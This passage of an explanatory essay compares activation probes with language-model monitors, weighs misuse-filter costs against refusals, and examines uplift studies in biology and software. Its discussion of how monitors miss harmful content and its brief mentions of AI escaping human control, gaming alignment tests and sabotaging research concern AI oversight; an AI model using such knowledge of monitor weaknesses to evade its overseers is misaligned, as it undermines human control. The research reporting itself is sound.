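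They also varied how much computation the reviewer could use. Even with a small fraction of the computation the coding model had used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. But the test contained only bugs that someone had already found, so any new bugs a reviewer discovered would not count toward its results.

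Recall matters more if developers stop looking for bugs themselves, because a reviewer that finds half the bugs adds to a careful human review but is a poor replacement for one. Trębacz said in the talk that some developers had begun to rely on the reviewer.

### Activation probes and language-model monitors

Computing power can be the largest cost of running a monitor that reads everything a model processes. An activation probe avoids most of this cost by reusing internal states that the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of one), while a separate language-model monitor with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

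Comparing probes with prompted language models at equal cost heavily favors the probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that Google DeepMind's best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as prompted versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. On the probe's budget, the language model could check at most one prompt in 10,000, so it would miss nearly all of these requests.

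Their measure was a weighted average of misses and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for ordinary prompts. They also tried eight other prompts for the rival language model, without much improvement.

If the language model can check only a small share of prompts, it is best used on those that are hard for the probe to classify. If Flash reads a random 8% of prompts, it can catch at most 8% of the bad ones. Kramár and colleagues instead relied on the probe when its score was very high or very low and sent the 8% in between to Flash. This combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. Unlike a cascade that passes on only the prompts the probe flags, it can also catch bad prompts with middling probe scores.

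Another way to value a probe is by the size of the separate monitor it could replace. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal values, matched a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. A detector made by retraining the model's final layer beat separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

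#### A 20-point lead, and what it was measured against

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report a larger advantage for probes in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They work at the AI developer Reflection AI and tested a probe on the company's model, Beam. They set every monitor to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% by reading the text.

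The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages, whereas Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model given only a prompt and one attempt per passage. A text monitor trained on the same labels would be a stronger baseline. Part of the probe's lead may come from its training data, just as part of the lead in the equal-compute tests of debate may come from what the better method was given beforehand.

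Matching the monitors on the calibration data also didn't give them equal false-alarm rates on other data. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 18 and Kimi K3 flagged one. The probe had far more chances to raise a false alarm because it scored every token, while Kimi K3 scored whole sessions. On single requests about cyberattacks, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 75.5% and 2.9% for Kimi K3. When Alfano and colleagues compared the monitors across false-alarm rates below 10%, all three language models they tested did better than the probe on these requests.

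The probe's running cost also depends on how it is counted. The headline figure is a 0.6% loss of output with 64 simultaneous users, but the probe had its own graphics processor in addition to the four running the model, so output per processor fell by about 20%. When the probe shared the existing four, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. A company short of processors would still share them, but one whose customers need fast responses might buy the fifth.

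#### Adapting probes and keeping them working

Probes need few labelled examples to adapt to a new workload. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 32 labelled examples from the new setting raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than the AUROC of a prompted language model with 70 billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

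AUROC doesn't account for the base rate, and a high score doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work where a monitor that scored 0.998 may not have identified the malicious content, and where acting on a critic that scored 0.94 could make an agent less successful.

Upkeep adds to a probe's running costs. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that a probe depends on the internal states of one version of a model, but developers routinely compress and fine-tune their models. Each update means testing the probe again and perhaps retraining it. A monitor that reads text doesn't depend on those internal states.

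#### Simple probes and sparse autoencoders

Some researchers have tried to improve on simple probes with sparse autoencoders. These networks represent a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and people can often recognize what a feature stands for. A classifier built on these features might need less data and learn fewer accidental patterns.

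*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on more than a hundred classification datasets, including hard conditions such as scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled examples. The autoencoders sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of ordinary methods, such as linear probes (linear classifiers trained on the model's raw internal states), brought no consistent improvement. They also looked promising for spotting badly labelled data, but simpler methods did about as well. Training an autoencoder takes far more compute than training a linear probe, so matching the probe's performance isn't enough to justify using an autoencoder as a monitor.

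The evidence is mixed. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that classifiers using autoencoder features outperformed probes on raw internal states when little computation was available for each case. With more computation, it recommends asking the model a question about the text and probing its internal states as it processes the question.

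### Refusals and computing costs of misuse filters

AI companies also run monitors on conversations with the public to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A false alarm here means that a harmless question is refused. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first monitor of this kind added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless questions. The new one adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless questions, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop in refusals.

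Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs, including their own build of the older one.

| Filter | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Production traffic refused | Serious failures in attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
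| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Their build of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for the system as first reported. The new filter cuts refusals by 87% relative to the reported figure, but by about a third relative to their build. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the smaller reduction is a better guide to what the new design itself contributed.

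In the third design, the small classifier reads all traffic, using about a third as much computation as the larger one would, and passes about 10% of it on to the larger one. The total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 of the computation needed to run the larger classifier on all traffic. In the fourth design, the probe uses almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of 0.055. This matches the eightfold reduction from the third design that Cunningham and colleagues report.

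The cheaper filter, though, refuses 500 people per million queries, compared with 360 for the third design. If the older filter's 23.7% is the right starting point, the cheaper filter saves about 6% of the cost of running the model. At a hypothetical price of one cent a query, the company saves roughly $580 per million queries and refuses 140 more people, or about $4 saved for each extra refusal. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who gets refused and how serious their question was.

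The failure counts don't show which design catches the most. The last three filters had one, two and five serious failures, which are statistically indistinguishable, and even the difference between the first and the last could be due to chance.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. A filter that rarely affects the public may still refuse a research chemist's harmless requests every day. In tests of the first-generation filter, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported false-alarm rates of 1.50% on chemistry questions from a general exam collection and 26.05% on expert-level ones. Larger classifiers generally did better on such questions. The new probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

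Some kinds of monitoring have an overhead well above 1%. OpenAI's system for monitoring its most capable models during training and testing runs probes on every token and passes suspicious cases to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. The most serious alerts page the company's safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A false alarm at this stage can interrupt three teams and halt a training run, so the later stages have to be far more precise than a classifier whose mistakes lead only to a retry.

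## Choosing the control group in an uplift study

A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons will also block some harmless questions, which is justified only if the model would otherwise help someone make such a weapon. Researchers measure that help with uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with an AI system and a control group attempts it without. If T is the success rate with the system and C is the control group's success rate, uplift is either the difference, T − C, or the ratio, T / C.

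The size of C depends on what the researchers let the control group use. In the invented example below, 18% of novices complete a task with a new model.

| Control group | Its success rate | Uplift from the new model | Decision it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet as it was in 2023 | 5% | 3.6-fold | Tracking how far AI has raised a danger since then |
| Today's internet, AI blocked | 6% | 3-fold | Judging what AI adds in total, or whether to adopt it at all |
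| An older model | 12% | 1.5-fold | Deciding whether to upgrade |
| The AI tools everyone now has | 15% | 1.2-fold | Deciding whether to release one more model |

A company that tests every new model against 2023 resources keeps the same baseline from year to year, whereas today's internet keeps changing. A government deciding how strictly to control laboratory supplies needs to know what people can do with AI of any kind, so a control group without AI suits it better than one with an older model. For a developer about to release a model, the AI tools everyone now has are current practice, and they are also the relevant comparison under safety rules that count only the risk added beyond existing models.

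### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory used an internet-only control group. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of objectives, but no instructions and nobody to ask.

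Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76, the control group, had the internet alone. Active Site blocked AI websites and AI search summaries for the control group, on participants' devices and on the network. It also blocked email and messaging for everyone. Before they were assigned to groups, all participants took the same four-hour course in using AI models. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

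The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by about two and a half.

The interval is that wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It had little of what the FDA calls assay sensitivity on its main outcome, because the full sequence was too hard for almost everyone in both groups.

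To get more from the data, Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, according to the model). Under the same model, the probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. The upper limit is probably the most useful result because it makes a large average effect from mid-2025 models unlikely.

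The two groups differed more in how far they got. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059), and the AI group did so about six days sooner.

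The trial ended after eight weeks, which was too early to show whether this progress counts as dangerous. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. If so, the completion rates understate the risk from someone with a year to work. But if the last steps need skills that AI can't teach, reaching them sooner doesn't help much.

### Benchmarks on which models beat experts

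Anyone who had read only the benchmark results would have expected a much larger effect. The Virology Capabilities Test asks difficult questions about solving practical laboratory problems, and a leading model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. A policymaker will probably conclude from that figure that AI can turn a novice into an expert, or from 5.2% and 6.6% that AI makes no difference.

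Both results can be right because they compare different things. The benchmark compares a model working alone with an expert working alone on written questions. The trial compares novices who have a model with novices who have the internet on work done by hand. A model that outscores an expert may still add little if the internet already supplies what novices need, if they can't get the right answer out of the model, or if what they lack is manual skill.

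Hong and colleagues found some evidence for each of these explanations. The control group did much better than expected at growing cells, a task the planners had thought would require a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In a task that required exact designs, the models often gave wrong details. People with AI requested materials sooner than the control group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

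People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and more skilled users might have benefited more. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### Novices at a computer

Testing novices on written tasks against an internet-only control group helps show whether the control group or the type of work explains the contrast. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, with 57 people and eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten participants had no science background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours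 for some tasks.

AI raised accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the participants with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Both control groups had the internet without AI, so the type of work probably explains much of why AI helped far more here than in the laboratory. The two studies also differed in their participants and in the time allowed, so we can't tell exactly how much it explains.

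Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without AI 5.1%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the comparison doesn't show how far novices with AI would lag behind experts with AI. The models also usually scored higher alone than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for instance, the best model scored 49.2% alone and novices with AI 25.3%. The novices' lead over experts therefore mostly reflects the models' knowledge, as in the studies where accepting an AI's answer was better than trying to improve on it.

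In one set of tasks, AI brought no benefit. The control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference that could have been chance. The researchers had given every participant the published paper that described the underlying method, so nobody needed AI to find it. Similarly, in the debate experiments with a hidden story, much of the apparent benefit came from giving the judge missing information. An uplift study can therefore give a large or small result depending on whether the control group starts with the key document. But this result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

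### Earlier and smaller trials

In 2024, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each tested whether language models helped people plan a biological attack on paper. Both gave their control groups access only to the internet, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the models. The models they tested were much weaker than today's.

In 2025, Anthropic ran its own trials in which participants planned how to obtain biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, these trials found notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants, so few that chance could strongly affect the results. A good plan on paper also may not show much about what a person could actually do. In interviews included in *STREAM*, a reporting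 standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, many people who had run uplift studies considered paper tasks a highly dubious stand-in for a real threat.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 finished the procedure, compared with one of the five without it.

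Everyone who failed could try a second time. The paper gives the final totals as four of five with AI and three of five without, but it also reports that only one more person in the control group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make that group's total two. The success rate with AI was 3 times the control group's on the first attempt, and either 1.3 or 2 times over both attempts. With only five people per group, none of these ratios is reliable.

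This control group also had more than the internet, because an expert gave brief guidance to participants in either group who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why people without AI did so well. The procedure had the opposite weakness to Active Site's core tasks, because AI can't improve the result much if most of the control group can finish without it.

| Trial | Work | Control group | Result with AI | Result without AI |
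|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory, eight weeks | Internet, with AI blocked | 5.2% finished | 6.6% finished |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Laboratory, three days, two attempts | Internet, with expert help when stuck | 4 of 5 finished | 3 of 5 finished (or 2) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer, up to 13 hours | Internet, with AI off-limits | About 17% correct | About 5% correct |

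#### How much uplift is worrying?

Hong and colleagues say researchers haven't agreed on how much uplift for novices is meaningful. Zhang and colleagues use experts' scores as a point of comparison. Romero-Severson and colleagues would start from a description of the attacker. For a lone amateur who wants to cause alarm, the measure could be whether the person completes the procedure with poor equipment. For someone who needs a certain amount of a toxin, it could be how much of a harmless substitute the person produces.

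A threshold set as a ratio also depends on the control group's success rate. If 25% of the control group succeeds, even a perfect AI system can produce at most a fourfold uplift, so a rule that applied only at fivefold could never take effect. If hardly anyone in the control group succeeds, the ratio can be large even though few people succeed with AI, as when successes rise from one in a thousand to five in a thousand, a fivefold uplift. Stating both success rates avoids these problems.

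### How AI gets into the control group

The label "internet only" doesn't guarantee that a control group worked without AI. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list several ways in which the two groups in an uplift study can become mixed:

- Search engines show AI-written answers, and some ordinary web pages contain AI-written text.
- Participants can use a chatbot at home in the evening and bring back what they learned. In a drug trial, by contrast, patients in the control group usually can't buy the drug in a shop.
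- Participants who know each other or work in the same room can pass on advice that came from an AI system.
- A bonus for success gives the control group a reason to cheat.

Some researchers avoid AI-written pages by limiting the control group to what McCaslin and colleagues, citing Anthropic, call "2023 level online resources". This is hard to do because researchers have to decide which current websites and search engines are close enough to those of 2023. Two teams could choose differently and end up with different control groups under the same name.

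A little algebra shows the effect of contamination. Suppose a share k of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as fully as the AI group does. The control group's measured success rate is then

(1 − k)C + kT,

and the measured difference between the groups is (1 − k)(T − C). With success rates like those in the study by Zhang and colleagues (5% without AI and 17% with it), a control group in which one person in five cheats would score 7.4%. The measured ratio would fall from 3.4 to 2.3. For a study of dangerous capabilities this is the worse direction for an error, because the model looks safer than it is.

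The two larger biology trials took different precautions against AI use in the control group. Zhang and colleagues told the control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, and recorded every use of the models on their own platform. They couldn't rule out AI use elsewhere, though most participants in the written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no bonus. Active Site used stricter technical blocks, but at home it could only tell people not to study. In its exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it. Contamination could have hidden part of an effect in that trial, but it is unlikely to explain the small difference in completion, since nearly everyone in both groups failed.

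Contamination can also make AI look better than it is. If only the AI group receives training, the training may also teach them some biology. McCaslin and colleagues therefore suggest training both groups, as Active Site did. They also recommend that researchers monitor participants' devices, describe what they did to prevent contamination, and report the cases they found.

### Developers who were slower with AI

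Uplift studies of software work ask whether AI makes people more productive, and developers of AI systems want the answer partly because faster programming could speed up AI research itself. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It ran as follows:

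1. Sixteen developers listed real tasks in open-source projects on which they had worked for an average of five years.
2. They predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The control group therefore consisted of tasks instead of people, and each developer worked under both conditions.
4. The developers finished the work, made any changes that a reviewer asked for, and reported the time they had spent.

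The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Of the 246 tasks, those where AI was allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Outside economists had predicted a 39% saving, and outside machine learning specialists 38%.

In an earlier experiment, developers who built a simple web server finished 56% faster with AI. That task is a standard exercise that language models have probably seen many times in training, and the control group had no special knowledge to help them. METR's control group was much harder to beat because its developers knew their own code very well. Other studies found gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code or submitted code changes, which AI can inflate by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. METR's study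 avoided this by having developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

In the control condition, developers could still use search engines, some of which use AI, so the trial strictly measured what coding assistants and chatbots add to an ordinary search engine. Developers could also choose not to use AI when it was allowed, so the 19% is the effect of being allowed to use AI. An employer deciding whether to provide these tools would want to know that effect.

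Becker and colleagues stress that the result applies to experienced people working on large projects with high standards. The study also tested tools from the first half of 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and today's coding agents are far better.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trusted the trial's design. More and more developers were refusing to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI.

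The trial had 57 developers, including ten of the original 16, and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). On their own, these figures suggest that AI had a modest benefit or none.

Yet 30% to 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Another compared going back to the old methods to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

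If a developer withholds tasks that AI would speed up, the trial will underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer withholds two of the four, AI saves one hour out of the remaining eight, or 12.5%. If the developer withholds all four, the trial will show no benefit, even if the researchers randomize the remaining tasks correctly.

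Other problems made AI look less useful. Some developers didn't finish tasks after learning they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the average time without AI was too short. Developers who ran a coding agent often worked on something else while they waited, and had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers who would have worked without AI at the higher rate.

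METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. This is reasonable, because developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, but it is not certain, because the 2025 trial had shown how wrong such expectations can be. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a 6% speed-up over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers' expectations therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, and leaving out such tasks would hide part of the benefit. These estimates cover only tasks that developers were willing to submit, and the gain might be much larger on those they refused to risk doing by hand.

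### Which tasks to time

Even with willing participants, the result depends on which tasks the two groups do. METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people do the work they would have chosen before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do the work they choose now that AI is available. Uplift in value is how much more value they produce in the same time when they choose their tasks freely both with and without AI.

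In one of METR's examples, a programmer works eight hours a day writing documents and code changes. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so the programmer needs some of each. The best plan, with or without AI, is to spend four hours on each. That produces 4 documents and 0.8 code changes without AI, or 4 of each with it.

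| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 hours without AI ÷ 4.8 hours with it | 67% |
| Value | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 124% |
| New tasks | 24 hours without AI ÷ 8 hours with it | 200% |

The programmer, the tools and the working day are the same in every row. A study whose control group does today's tasks without AI would measure an uplift of 200%, although nobody would have spent 20 hours on those four code changes without AI. A study that uses an old list of tasks would measure 67% and miss the benefit of switching to work that AI has made quick.

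People who plan their time well should always get the three measures in this order, but METR warns that real people can misjudge where AI helps them, which could change the order. In METR's developer trials, participants chose their own tasks knowing they might have to do them without AI. The tasks were therefore probably somewhere between the old kind and the new, which makes it hard to translate the measured uplift into value.

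### Substitutes for a control group

When people won't work without AI, researchers can ask them to imagine doing so. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median estimates were a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work, depending on the wording, and a 3 times increase in speed. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group surveyed.

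There are good reasons to doubt the higher estimates. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public output for two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR invited by email replied, and they may be unusually interested in AI. However, surveys are cheap enough to repeat every year, and a change in the answers might be informative even if the estimates themselves are wrong.

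Another approach is to estimate how long work that people did with AI would have taken without it. Epoch AI, a research group, had language models make such estimates for code that engineers wrote with AI. It treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. METR (2026) estimated time savings from records of coding sessions and likewise calls its estimate a soft upper bound on the real uplift. These estimates measure uplift on new tasks, the highest of the three figures in the example above.

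Companies that adopt AI later than others can also serve as a control group. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used this approach with records from 718 firms, comparing how work changed at firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, the delay came from human code review. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. A trial that times one developer on one task could miss this extra work because it falls on a colleague. Firms choose when to adopt AI, however, so early adopters may differ from late ones in other ways. There will also eventually be no late adopters left to serve as controls.

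#### An older model as the control

If the control group uses an older model, no one has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because METR chose the task, participants couldn't withhold the work on which the better model would help most. But the pilot covers only one task, which may suit Fable 5 unusually well or badly.

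The result is useful to a laboratory deciding whether to move its researchers to the newer model. It doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working unaided. If Opus 4.6 made people five times faster on this task, Fable 5 would make them nine times faster. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 would make them only 1.8 times faster.

#### What a control group without AI can still show

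Researchers can measure that total directly only with a control group that has no AI, and some people are still willing to join one. In Active Site's trial, 64 of the 76 people in the control group attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, almost the same proportion as in the AI group (64 of 77). The participants were paid beginners doing unfamiliar work that researchers had chosen for them, so they had no habit of using AI for it and no tasks to hold back. Biology trials like this one can probably keep their control groups for some time, if researchers can keep AI out of the search results.

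For software work, METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants do with or without AI. It also considered assigning each developer to one condition for the whole trial. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Trials also become more expensive as AI takes over longer tasks, because researchers have to pay people for more hours to do the same work without AI.

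A comparison with developers working without AI may also be starting to measure something different. In early 2025, those developers were working much as they always had. A developer who has relied on coding agents for a year may have become slower without them, and a trial would count that loss as part of AI's benefit. The trial would then correctly measure how much a company would lose if its AI tools stopped working tomorrow, but overstate how much the company had gained by adopting them.

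## Deciding whether better than the alternative is good enough

In the invented monitor example, human reviewers missed 70 of 100 bad actions and the monitor missed 20. A company with a relative standard adopts the best available option, so it replaces the reviewers with the monitor. A company with an absolute standard adopts only options that stay within a set limit, say five misses in 100. Both the reviewers and the monitor exceed that limit, so this company wouldn't run the agent at all.

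### The case for each standard

If the agent is going to run anyway, rejecting the monitor lets 50 more bad actions through. A limit that no available method can meet protects people only if it stops the activity. This is the best argument for the relative standard, and it resembles Demsetz's criticism of comparing real arrangements with ideal ones.

Relative evidence is also much easier to collect. Anthropic needed about a thousand sessions to show that its classifier caught far more planted commands than people did. Showing with 95% confidence that a disaster happens in fewer than one case in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent cases with no disasters. Researchers don't yet know what to count for the gravest dangers. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape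 human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

The absolute standard makes most sense when a failure would be severe and permanent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, point out that other dangerous industries have numerical limits. They cite US requirements of fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 hours and less than one case of reactor core damage per 10,000 years of operation. They also show why a relative improvement may not be enough. If people must oversee one new AI system after another, and each time have a probability p of losing control for good, the chance that they still have control after n systems is

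(1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is 10%, that chance falls below one half at the seventh system. A method that halves p to 5% is much better than the alternative, but the chance still falls below one half at the fourteenth system.

The argument for the relative standard assumes that the activity will continue even if nobody adopts the method, while the argument for the absolute standard assumes that someone can stop it.

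### Shah and Collman on imperfect methods

In 2024, researchers argued about this under Kenton and colleagues' post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Joe Collman asked why anyone should expect research on debate to make the world safer (*All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*). He thought that before the research produced a method that really works, it would probably produce one that seems to work and then fails catastrophically.

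Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that this objection would count against nearly all alignment work, since some fatal flaw might always remain. Removing some of the ways AI could go wrong should reduce the danger, unless people respond by taking more risks, which is known as risk compensation. Shah thought this effect was usually too small to matter. He guessed that the people who put seat belts in cars didn't worry about it much, and noted that safety work in many fields has still reduced risk.

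Collman accepted that record but doubted that it applied to AI. Collman worried less about drivers speeding up than about car designers and regulators relaxing once seat belts exist. Developers can build AI without understanding it, and a single failure could be irreversible, so nobody may have a chance to correct an overconfident estimate. Collman also thought the perceived risk from AI could fall much further than the actual risk.

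That last point can be made exact. Suppose a safety method reduces the risk of each deployment by a share A, while decision-makers believe that it reduces the risk by a share B. If they deploy more until the total risk seems to be back where it started, they will multiply the number of deployments by 1 / (1 − B). The actual total risk is then

(1 − A) / (1 − B)

times what it was before. A method that halves the risk but that people believe removes 80% of it would make the total two and a half times as high. This assumes that people use up all of the safety they think they have gained, and most probably use up only part. A comment under *notes on risk compensation* draws the practical conclusion that when B is much larger than A, it is worth spending time telling people the difference. Otherwise the project does more harm than good.

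Shah then separated risk compensation from opportunity cost, the possibility that weak measures use up the will to adopt stronger ones. How much this matters depends on how much people would give up for safety, how much time is left, and whether the stronger measure is feasible. Shah was fairly optimistic about the first two and pessimistic about feasibility, giving a complete ban on research into the most capable AI less than a 5% chance. Collman replied that the list left out how much safety each measure provides. Collman also worried that government officials who see several companies' safety teams working on debate may conclude that experts consider it sufficient, when those experts merely doubt that anything stronger is achievable.

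Shah answered that if all work on building safe AI stopped tomorrow, the world would develop AI about as fast as before. If so, abandoning imperfect methods would gain very little. Collman was considering a different future in which governments coordinate well enough to restrain the most reckless developers, and the main danger comes from careful people who are slightly too confident.

Collman and Shah eventually traced their disagreement to whether technical work could improve the odds by itself. Collman expected disaster without impressive international coordination, whatever technical researchers achieved in the time available. Shah agreed that anyone who believes this should regard much technical work, including debate, as harmful because it weakens the will to coordinate, but he believed technical work could help even without such coordination.

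Neither of them had measurements of how decision-makers respond to new safety methods. Developers using Claude Code's auto mode tend to leave the agent unsupervised for longer, which may be a small case of risk compensation. Auto mode could still be a net improvement. Collman's concern seems strongest as a reason to study how methods fail. He conceded that research into when debate would fail catastrophically could be useful, but had much less hope for research that only raises debate's scores. Fabien Roger, who also took part, suggested a test of this kind, in which researchers train AI systems to sabotage a research project and see whether the countermeasures work.

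### Fewer injury crashes, and a freeway ban

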